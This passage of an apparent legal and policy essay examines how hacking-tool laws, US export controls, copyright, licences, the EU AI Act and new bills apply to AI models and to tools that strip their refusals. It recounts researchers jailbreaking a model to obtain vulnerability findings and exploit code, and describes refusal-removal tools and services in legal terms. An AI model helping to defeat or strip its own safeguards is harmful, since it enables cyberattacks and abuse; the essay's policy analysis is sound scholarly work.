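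She would also be safe under a national law that copied Article 6, because she didn't design the program primarily for crime and didn't intend anyone to commit a crime with it. A German court would probably reach the same result from the program's purpose alone, even if she had known that some people would misuse it.

In Britain, her legal position depends on what she believed when she supplied the program. She did not intend a crime, and a prosecutor following the guidance would probably decide against charging her, because the tool has many lawful users. She would be at greater risk of prosecution if a stranger had written to her about breaking into a hospital's computers and she had sent him a copy, because she would then have had reason to think that copy was likely to be used in a crime.

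The result changes everywhere if she builds the program for burglars, advertises it on a crime forum and helps buyers avoid detection. Her advertisements would be evidence of both the tool's purpose and her intent.

### Evidence that the laws discouraged research

Some researchers changed what they did because of these laws. In July 2007, shortly before Germany's section 202c took effect, the programmer Michael Rossberg left KisMAC, a free tool for finding and testing wireless networks, and blamed the new offence. Another developer took over the project, so the tool remained available. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Japan that it had sponsored, citing the difficulty of complying with the Wassenaar controls. Such contests pay researchers to reveal flaws so that manufacturers can fix them.

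The constitutional court's ruling did not end the worry in Germany. In January 2013, nearly four years later, an amendment tabled in a parliamentary inquiry still referred to uncertainty in security companies and universities (Bundestag, 2013). It recommended that the planned review of the computer-crime offences examine their effect on the search for security flaws.

These examples show that the fear was real, but not how much research it prevented. Most of the comments on the American draft were predictions by people who would have had to comply with it, and the government dropped the draft before anyone could test those predictions. Rossberg left before any court had interpreted the German offence, and he might have stayed if the 2009 ruling had come first.

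### Who has faced charges

Defenders of the tool offences reply that few researchers have been charged under them. The best-known cases support this, because the defendants could not plausibly claim to be supplying security testers. In Britain, Adam Mudd received a two-year sentence in 2017 after pleading guilty to offences that included supplying a tool for computer crime. He had created a paid service that customers used for about 1.7 million attacks on websites and other targets. Goncalo Esteves also received two years, in 2018, for running a service that let criminals check whether antivirus programs would detect their malware.

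The editor of the German computer magazine *iX* reported himself in 2008 for including hacking tools on a disc sold with the magazine, and prosecutors in Hanover declined to pursue him. The export controls have been enforced against their intended target at least once, when Munich prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers in 2023 with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence.

The reply is good evidence that prosecutors have used the laws sensibly, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because court records don't include people who abandoned their projects. A university's lawyers may advise against publishing even if the risk of prosecution is small. The *iX* editor did not learn that he was safe until after he had invited prosecutors to investigate him.

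Legal protection for tools also doesn't help researchers accused of hacking itself. In 2024 a court in Jülich, Germany, fined an IT contractor €3,000 for unlawfully accessing data. He had found a password in readable form in a company's software, used it to view the company's database, and helped expose the flaw. An appeal court upheld the conviction that November. Prosecutors did not need section 202c, which covers hacking tools, because they could charge him with accessing the database.

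## Can export controls reach AI models and the tools that alter them?

American export rules exempt free hacking tools because anyone can already download them. When the United States first added AI models to its export-control list in January 2025, it also exempted models whose developers had published the weights.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in President Biden's last week in office. The rule tightened controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). Companies had 120 days to prepare.

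The rule did not cover published weights. It also left out any closed model trained with less computing than the most advanced published one, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explained in *The Parting Blow*. The threshold would therefore have risen with each large open release. If a Chinese laboratory had published a model trained with twice as much computing as any earlier open model, American companies could have exported the weights of every closed model trained with less computing than the new one.

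This made some sense because a licence protects little when foreigners can download something comparable. Software companies had made the same argument about foreign encryption products in the 1990s. But the computing power used in training is only a rough measure of ability, and a closed model trained with less of it could still be better at hacking than the open model used to set the threshold.

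On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS did not formally remove the entry for model weights from the regulations until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

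### What counts as published

The published exclusion in the eCFR removes software or technology from the export rules once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further dissemination. Posting it on a public website is enough. The only exceptions are some encryption software and gun files that are ready for a machine. The exclusion covers published model weights whether lawyers class them as software or technology.

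Heretic, the free program that removes refusals, is therefore outside the rules while it is in a public GitHub repository. So are the thousands of modified models that anyone can download from Hugging Face. The exclusion also allows a scientist who intends to publish a paper or an algorithm to send it to a foreign co-author, a journal editor or the organisers of an open conference without a licence.

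A file can be widely held and still not count as published if its dissemination is restricted. A company restricts dissemination when it sends a modified model to paying customers and forbids them to share it, and so does someone who keeps the model in a repository for invited members. Some developers attach conditions to their open weights, such as limits on who may redistribute them, and officials could argue that a model released on those terms was never published. That would be strange, because the rules would be stricter for a developer who tried to limit misuse than for one who attached no conditions.

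### The letter of 12 June 2026

Export controls reached a widely used AI model for the first time in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

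Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to an administration official in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

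On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. This is a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for a named item, and it takes effect without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

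In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. The requirement therefore applied to a customer in Toronto, a French engineer on a work visa in California, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

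Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the model would reach the wrong users. The exemption covered only Mythos, so for a few days selected users could use the model with fewer safeguards, but nobody outside Anthropic could use the one with strong safeguards. Officials were evidently more willing to rely on a list of trusted users than on the model's refusals.

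The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. The company promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and to report significant jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

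Officials had responded to a method of defeating safeguards by restricting the model rather than the method. Restricting the model was practical only because Anthropic ran it on its own servers.

### The government's reasons and its critics

The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on a risk evaluation, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026).

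If the danger was as serious as Sacks believed, officials had a good reason to avoid a process that takes months. But they never published their evidence, and Anthropic disputed it in detail. The company reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open-weight models. Anthropic wanted its product back and chose the tests itself, but the government could have responded by publishing a test that only Fable passed.

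In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had similar capabilities and whether the department had tested all the models by the same standard. If the unrestricted models did have similar capabilities, the order had denied foreigners one American source of help with hacking but left them free to use others.

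Critics also objected to the use of export control powers. Ten days before the letter, the White House had issued an executive order that set up a voluntary system for testing new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. CEPA, an American think tank, argued that the shutdown hurt people who defend computer systems and angered allies. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

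Some suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new restriction. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. None of this proves a bad motive, but a published standard would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

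Kessler told the House committee that AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company deciding whether to join the voluntary testing system would presumably take that into account.

### Was remote access an export?

A person who uses Fable types a prompt and receives a reply, while the weights stay on the server. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the government's legal authority "plausible" but thought it depended on which of three things officials wanted to control.

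| What officials might control | Whom it would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can reach them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who ask for them | The letter named the models, not particular outputs |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS had treated remote use of software as outside the rules |

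The letter seems to have relied on the broadest of these. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the agency concluded that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no controlled technology or source code. The opinions were still on the agency's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

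The government had a further problem with foreigners inside the United States. The rules treat a "release" of technology or source code to such a person as an export to their home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. A Fable customer sees less than that, since the model's weights, design and source code stay hidden.

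The government could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself had warned that Chinese laboratories were doing this. But the rules do not treat giving ordinary software's object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work. The essay concludes that the possibility of distillation should not make every use of a model an export. The government's argument would be stronger against a customer who sent millions of systematic questions than against someone who asked for help with a spreadsheet.

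Officials could instead have argued that some answers were themselves controlled technology. Under this theory, giving a foreigner working instructions for a controlled hacking product would transfer technology as well as provide a service. But the government would normally have to identify the controlled product and show that the information is required to develop, produce or use it, and the letter did neither.

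In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't provide that power. The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, since Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency already has.

BIS took a safer legal route in November 2026 with a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which it issued to stop foreign companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power from data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence to export or transfer the chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The licence covers the supply of hardware,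 so BIS does not have to treat each remote session as an export.

### Military intelligence as a reason for a worldwide ban

The letter cited BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, which lets the agency require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will support military intelligence in certain countries. The countries include China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, along with those under heavier American restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea.

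It defines that support narrowly. The item must help someone develop, produce, operate or maintain equipment on the US Munitions List or certain other military lists, and the equipment must serve a military-intelligence body such as Russia's GRU. Lutnick did not explain how Fable would do this. A foreign spy agency would want a model that finds software flaws, but breaking into a computer does not necessarily involve listed military equipment.

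The worldwide scope is even harder to justify from the text, because Canada and France are not among the countries it covers. The government's best argument relies on the word "diversion", since a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Singapore and Anthropic could not reliably tell who its users were. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but it calls a licence requirement for every foreign person "without precedent". The diversion argument would also justify a worldwide ban on almost any powerful online service, which is a very broad reading of a power over specific exports.

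Under the same regulation, officials review licence applications with a presumption of denial. Anthropic could apply, but under a strict reading it had little chance of success. Lutnick eventually restored access by exempting users and then dropping the requirement.

### Did other agencies have to agree?

The letter's other legal basis was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on "emerging and foundational technologies". The text reproduced by FindLaw sets out two steps:

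1. The President runs a process in which several departments identify technologies essential to national security. It must include a period for public comment.
2. The Commerce Secretary controls exports of the technologies identified in that process. He may use interim controls, including a letter informing a company that it needs a licence.

Kessler confirmed that the order to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review. He testified that none was required, because is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. His answer fits the military-intelligence regulation, which lets BIS inform a company directly. It fits the 2018 act less well, because the act lets the Secretary send a letter only about technology that the departments have already identified. If they had not identified models like Fable, Lutnick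 could not use the act to control them.

Anthropic would have had trouble taking this objection to court, because the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act that helped defeat the states' gun-file suit would apply here too. Legion LegalTech, a California company that builds software for lawyers, sued on 23 June on different grounds. Its complaint argued that the order exceeded the powers Congress had granted, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The company's developers included Canadians working from Canada, and it called the harm to its business "existential".

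### A possible speech claim

Legion also argued that Fable and its outputs were "informational materials", such as publications, films and artworks, which American sanctions law protects from presidential restriction. Harvard Law Review describes this protection as a limit that the ordinary export regulations lack. But the section of the 2018 act that Lutnick cited refers to the protection and does not let the Secretary control technology covered by it.

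This gave Legion a better argument than the essay suggests, but the argument had two weaknesses. The cross-reference limits only the 2018 section, so the government could still rely on the military-intelligence regulation. The protection also traditionally covers material that already exists, whereas a model writes its answer after the customer asks.

Anthropic could also rely on the exclusion for published information, which Harvard Law Review calls a "plausible out" for the company. The exclusion covers information available by subscription to any individual who wants to buy it, and until 12 June Fable came close to that description. There was no export unless using Fable transfers its technology to the user, and if it does, Anthropic had arguably published that technology by selling access to the public. The government could answer that customers never received the model and that Anthropic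 limited what they could do with it, but the first point undermines the claim that access was an export. The argument would not have worked for Mythos, which was never open to the public.

A constitutional claim would have resembled Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules in the 1990s. The requirement applied "until further notice", and customers who wanted to keep receiving Fable's answers had no quick way to get a judge to review it. But Bernstein wanted to publish his own scientific work, whereas a company that sells access to software must first show that the First Amendment covers what it sells. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, much as it had loosened the encryption rules before the Ninth Circuit could rehear Bernstein's case.

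### China's draft list

Chinese laboratories produce most of the capable open-weight models, so China's export rules could affect the supply of models to modify more than American rules do. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers models that contain restricted technology when they are deployed abroad, but not foreigners' access through an application programming interface (API), the usual way for one program to use another company's model. Lutnick's letter did cover foreigners' access.

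The draft also exempts technology that developers have already released as open source or published in papers. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that officials expect some developers to ask permission before they publish. In the United States, requiring that permission would raise the problem of prior restraint.

China's proposed export bans cover core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The bans have little to do with model refusals. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry calls the revision routine and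 denies that it targets any country.

If Beijing later refused to license new open releases, people who strip safeguards would have fewer strong models to work on, but they would still have GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and the other models already public. The draft is not yet final, but a separate rule has required advance registration of some transfers since 16 October, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) reported.

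### A free tool, a modified model and a paid service

An is-informed letter under the military-intelligence regulation can cover only items subject to the export rules, and a free tool in a public repository is not subject to them. To control Heretic, BIS would have to write a new exception to the exclusion for published material, as it did for gun files, and add an entry with a licence requirement to its control list.

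The exception would be hard to word. A printer-ready gun file produces a recognisable object, but a program that edits a model's weights to remove refusals may work much like one that edits them for research. If the exception also covered technical know-how, it could catch papers that explain how refusals work. American hosts such as GitHub would probably comply. A German programmer could still post the tool on a server outside the United States, and Americans could still give each other copies, as they can with gun files.

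BIS would need a similar exception for modified models on Hugging Face, and controlling them would achieve little while the tools and the original weights remained freely available. BIS could still use a letter to control a stripped model that a company hasn't published, even though the general entry for weights has been deleted. The company might then be tempted to publish the model and claim the exclusion for published material, but it would risk a dispute over whether the upload itself needed a licence.

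A paid service is easier to reach. Lutnick could send the same kind of letter he sent Anthropic to Abliteration, the startup that sells access to models stripped of their safeguards. The legal basis would be just as doubtful, but Anthropic switched its models off within hours and did not sue, and a small startup would probably do the same. Abliteration's customers would also need to check who and what uses its models. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to find every internal tool that might automatically send requests to a restricted model and every foreign employee who might use one.

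The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of the legal doubt about foreign customers if BIS first placed the company's models under export control. American customers could still use the service. Anthropic cut off its American customers only because it could not sort its users by nationality. A startup that checked passports could keep selling a stripped model to anyone in the United States, including people who intend to commit fraud. Its former customers abroad could download GLM-5.3 and remove its refusals themselves.

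## What other law applies to removing a model's safeguards today?

Someone in Ohio who removes an open-weight model's refusals and gives the result to an American neighbour hasn't exported anything, so the Commerce Department's export rules don't apply. No US federal statute or EU regulation appears to make the removal itself an offence. The laws that come closest protect copyright owners, computer owners and people shown in sexual images, whereas refusals mostly protect people outside these groups.

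### Is a refusal a digital lock?

Section 1201, which the film studios used against DeCSS, bans tools that defeat a measure controlling access to a copyrighted work. A developer who sued over a tool that removes a model's refusals would have to identify the copyrighted work that the refusals controlled access to. That work could be the weights, the model's replies, or copyrighted text that the model memorised in training.

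A refusal doesn't block access to an open model's weights, because anyone can download, read and copy the file. The Sixth Circuit considered a similar case in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004). Lexmark's printers rejected other companies' toner cartridges, and Static Control sold a chip that got around the check. The judges held that the check did not control access to the printer's software, since anyone who bought the printer could read the software from its memory. They compared it to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. It is also unsettled whether copyright covers weights, because a training program sets the numbers rather than a person.

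The replies are also hard to fit into the statute. A model composes its answer after the user asks, so a refusal doesn't block access to an existing work. American copyright also requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was a machine.

An AI developer's best precedent is probably *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), about a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically. The game's code was on players' own computers, but the Ninth Circuit held that Blizzard's anti-bot software controlled access to the live game world, which exists only while people play. A developer could argue that a model's answers also exist only when someone uses the model. But human artists had designed Blizzard's world, and players needed Blizzard's servers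 to enter it, whereas an open-weight model runs without the developer's servers.

American courts also disagree about whether a lock must be connected to copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit required a connection in a 2004 case about garage-door openers, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in *MDY*. A model's refusal to explain how to make a bomb has no connection to infringement, so the claim would fail in a court that followed the Federal Circuit.

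The argument is stronger for memorised text. Some models refuse to recite song lyrics or long passages from books, and a publisher could argue that this refusal controls access to its work. But the statute protects measures that require the copyright owner's authority, and the AI developer usually decides what the model will recite, not the publisher. A licensing deal between the two might change that. The publisher would still have to show that a tool for removing all kinds of refusals was primarily meant for extracting lyrics or book passages, or that it met one of the statute's other two tests.

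Section 1201 therefore probably doesn't cover a model's refusals, though no court appears to have decided the question. It could cover technical measures that restrict access to a model, such as encryption that stops a phone's owner from copying the weights of a model stored on the phone.

### The Copyright Office's decision on AI research

The Copyright Office considered a related question in 2024, during its regular review of exemptions from section 1201. Researchers had asked for permission to bypass protections on generative AI models in order to study bias. Supporters later widened the request to cover research into the trustworthiness of models more generally. They worried that companies could threaten testers with liability under the statute or close their accounts.

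The Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress followed its advice that October. The Office agreed that the research mattered, but thought the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption from section 1201 would not change. It also doubted that techniques such as jailbreak prompts circumvented an access control.

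The researchers didn't get the exemption, but the Office's reasoning helped them, because people who aren't circumventing a lock don't need one. The same reasoning makes a section 1201 claim against a removal tool seem weaker. If a prompt that defeats a refusal isn't circumvention, a developer making that claim would have to explain why an edit that defeats the same refusal is. But the Office was mostly considering models that companies run on their own servers, and its view doesn't bind a court. An exemption of this kind wouldn't have protected toolmakers anyway.

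### What model licences forbid

Many developers have given permission in advance for people to remove their models' safeguards. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, share and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. Those terms allow someone to strip the refusals from a model.

Other licences explicitly forbid removing safeguards. Under Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama 3.2 models, users may not "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", or help anyone else to do so.

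In general, though, only Meta can enforce its licence. Someone targeted by a scam written with a stripped model's help has no contract to sue under, and a prosecutor can't charge a person with breaking Meta's terms. Contract damages compensate the licensor for its own losses, which are hard to show when it gave the model away. Meta could ask a court to order an uploader to stop, or sue for copyright infringement, arguing that the licence no longer covered the copying. The copyright claim would require a court to decide whether anyone owns a copyright in weights, and a developer might prefer not to risk a ruling that no one does.

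Model licences are harder to enforce against a toolmaker. Heretic contains no model, and a programmer who has never downloaded Llama hasn't accepted Meta's terms. Meta might accuse him of inducing users to break their contracts, but his tool also works on models whose licences permit removing safeguards.

Hosts such as Hugging Face can remove a model that breaks their terms for uploaders, whatever the model's licence allows. Abliterated versions of Llama have been on Hugging Face for years, which suggests that Meta has not made much effort to have them removed.

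### Computer-crime law on one's own machine

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. A person who edits a model file on her own laptop does neither. The Supreme Court read the statute narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), where a police sergeant had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Court held that he had not broken this law because he was entitled to open the database, even though he misused his access. Breaking a model's licence on one's own machine is even further from hacking, since it involves no one else's computer.

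The statute would apply to someone who broke into a company's servers to steal a closed model's weights. It would also apply to someone who used a modified model to break into a hospital's network, just as if they had written the attack themselves.

Britain's offence of supplying articles for computer misuse could apply earlier. Its wording is broad enough to include model weights, and it covers articles meant to assist in a hacking offence as well as those used to commit one. An uploader who advertised a stripped model to criminals as a way to attack company networks would be taking a real legal risk, but one who offered the same file as a model that doesn't lecture its users probably would not, unless he believed it was likely to be used for hacking. Heretic's link to hacking is less direct, since it only produces a model that might help an attacker.

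Germany's offence depends on the program's purpose, so it probably wouldn't cover a general tool for removing refusals. The American statute has no equivalent to either offence. It bans trafficking in passwords and similar information for getting into a computer, but not in hacking software in general.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce serious dangers. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

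A company that changes someone else's model can become a provider too. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a working test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

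A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would have needed:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. If someone removes the model's refusals in an hour, on a graphics card that performs 100 trillion useful operations a second, the job takes 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. The modifier would have to do nearly six million times as much work to reach the threshold. The table shows how long the same card would have to run.

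| Original model | A third of its training computing | Time for one card to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with 10²³ operations | 3.3 × 10²² | About 11 years |
| The 70-billion-parameter example | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | About 670 years |
| Trained with 10²⁵ operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 1,060 years |

A faster machine or a slower method would change these times, but not by enough to matter.

The test therefore measures how much computing a modification uses, which is a poor way to identify people who remove safeguards. A hobbyist who removed all of a model's refusals in an afternoon would not become a provider, though a company that spent months teaching the model Icelandic and Finnish could. The Commission could answer that its fraction is only indicative, and that removing safeguards from a very capable model significantly changes the model's systemic risk however little computing it takes.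 That reading fits the general principle in the guidelines, but it would surprise modifiers who had relied on the fraction.

Becoming a provider might not change much, because the modifier's duties cover only the modification and the act doesn't require an ordinary general-purpose model to refuse anything in particular. The consequences would be more serious for models with systemic risk. Keeping a modified model private may not exempt the modifier. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that the act may cover models they never release. These rules don't apply to the developer of a removal tool, because the tool is not a general-purpose model.

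### Offences for tools that make sexual images

Legislators have been more willing to ban AI tools when the output is illegal or abusive in itself. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 made it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator" (CSA stands for child sexual abuse), with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The term covers anything, including a program or electronic information, "made or adapted for use for creating" such images or for helping to create them.

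This is closer to a ban on modified models than anything in the American or EU law discussed above. "Adapted" covers a lawful image model that someone retrains for abuse, and "electronic information" is broad enough to include a file of weights. Because possession is enough, prosecutors can act before anyone generates an image and without tracing the person who supplied the file.

The offence still depends on what the tool is for. On an ordinary reading, a program that strips refusals of every kind from text models is not made for creating abuse images. An image model with its safeguards removed is a harder case if its maker knew that it would produce such images and advertised this. Prosecutors could argue that he had adapted it for that use, while he would reply that he had only removed restrictions in general.

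The law also hindered people trying to prevent abuse, because testing whether a model can make these images may mean making some. In November 2025 the government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups to run such tests. Security researchers had needed similar protection from the laws on hacking tools.

Similar laws target apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. In January 2026 British ministers promised to use the same bill to criminalise the supply of "nudification" tools. California passed AB 621 in 2025, which defines a deepfake pornography service as a site, app or other service whose primary purpose is creating sexually explicit digital images. Victims and public lawyers can bring civil claims against people who knowingly help to make or spread such images without consent. A company can also be liable if it keeps providing an essential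 service to one of these sites after receiving evidence of what the site does, which gives hosts and payment firms a reason to drop it.

In 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the operators of nudification sites under general laws on unfair business practices. He later sued the gun-file sites too. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove the images, but it doesn't ban nudification apps.

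These laws were comparatively easy to write because nobody needs a program that makes sexual images of children, and few people have a good reason to undress a stranger in a photograph. A model without refusals can sometimes produce such images, but it can also write a crime novel or test a company's network, so a general ban would need a definition that these statutes don't contain.

### Whom the American bills would bind

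Congress considered several bills on advanced AI in 2026, and their main duties fall on the companies that train the most powerful models. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced in July, has the clearest text on this point. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times as many as the 70-billion-parameter example above. None of the bill's definitions covers a person who only supplies a tool.

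The bill might unintentionally cover people who only modify a model. It counts the computing used in the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Read literally, this could mean that someone who briefly retrained a frontier model had "trained" a model above the computing threshold. The better reading is that developers must have used that much computing themselves, since the bill's definition of a developer refers to training a model "using" the required quantity. California's SB 53, which is already law, is clearer because it refers to the computing the person used or intends to use. Editing weights without retraining would be even harder to classify as training.

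Even a modifier who counted as a frontier developer would have limited duties under the July text. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists transparency reports and serious-incident reporting as duties for every frontier developer. The duty to follow a published safety framework applies only to companies with gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A startup like Abliteration is unlikely to come close to $1 billion in AI spending.

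The bill addresses modification in two places, but both require reports only from the original developer, and anyone else who modifies the model has no duty to report anything. Publishing a model's weights is one of the bill's examples of a "substantial modification", so a developer would have to report on the risks before or when it released them. The bill also lists unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights among the incidents that developers must report. That provision was presumably aimed at intruders, but if a licence forbids removing safeguards, every copy without them might arguably count, and the developer would have to report changes it could not see.

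The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders suspending or restricting what a developer does with a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could stop the developer from releasing more copies, but it would not delete the copies people already had. It apparently also would not bind a host or modifier that was not a frontier developer.

Two unrelated bills share the name SAFE AI Act. The Senate bill of July 2026, the *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act*, has the stated purpose of prohibiting the federal government from using certain AI models, according to AIP's page on the bill (2026). That purpose does not cover private parties who modify models.

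The House proposal is the *Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act*. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced an outline on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes duties that all fall on developers, with government evaluators working inside AI companies, federal safety standards, and a power to block the release of dangerous models.

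| Proposal | Stage | Who would have the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, later revised | Companies that train frontier models |
| House SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Developers of frontier models |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill, December 2026 | Developers who want to release advanced models |
| Talks led by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | No text by mid-September 2026 | Developers of the most capable models |
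| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October 2026 | Frontier developers |
| Senate SAFE AI Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Federal agencies |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The negotiators led by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were discussing a duty to design models to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, names Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies this would affect. Anthropic's own draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a developer's model, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

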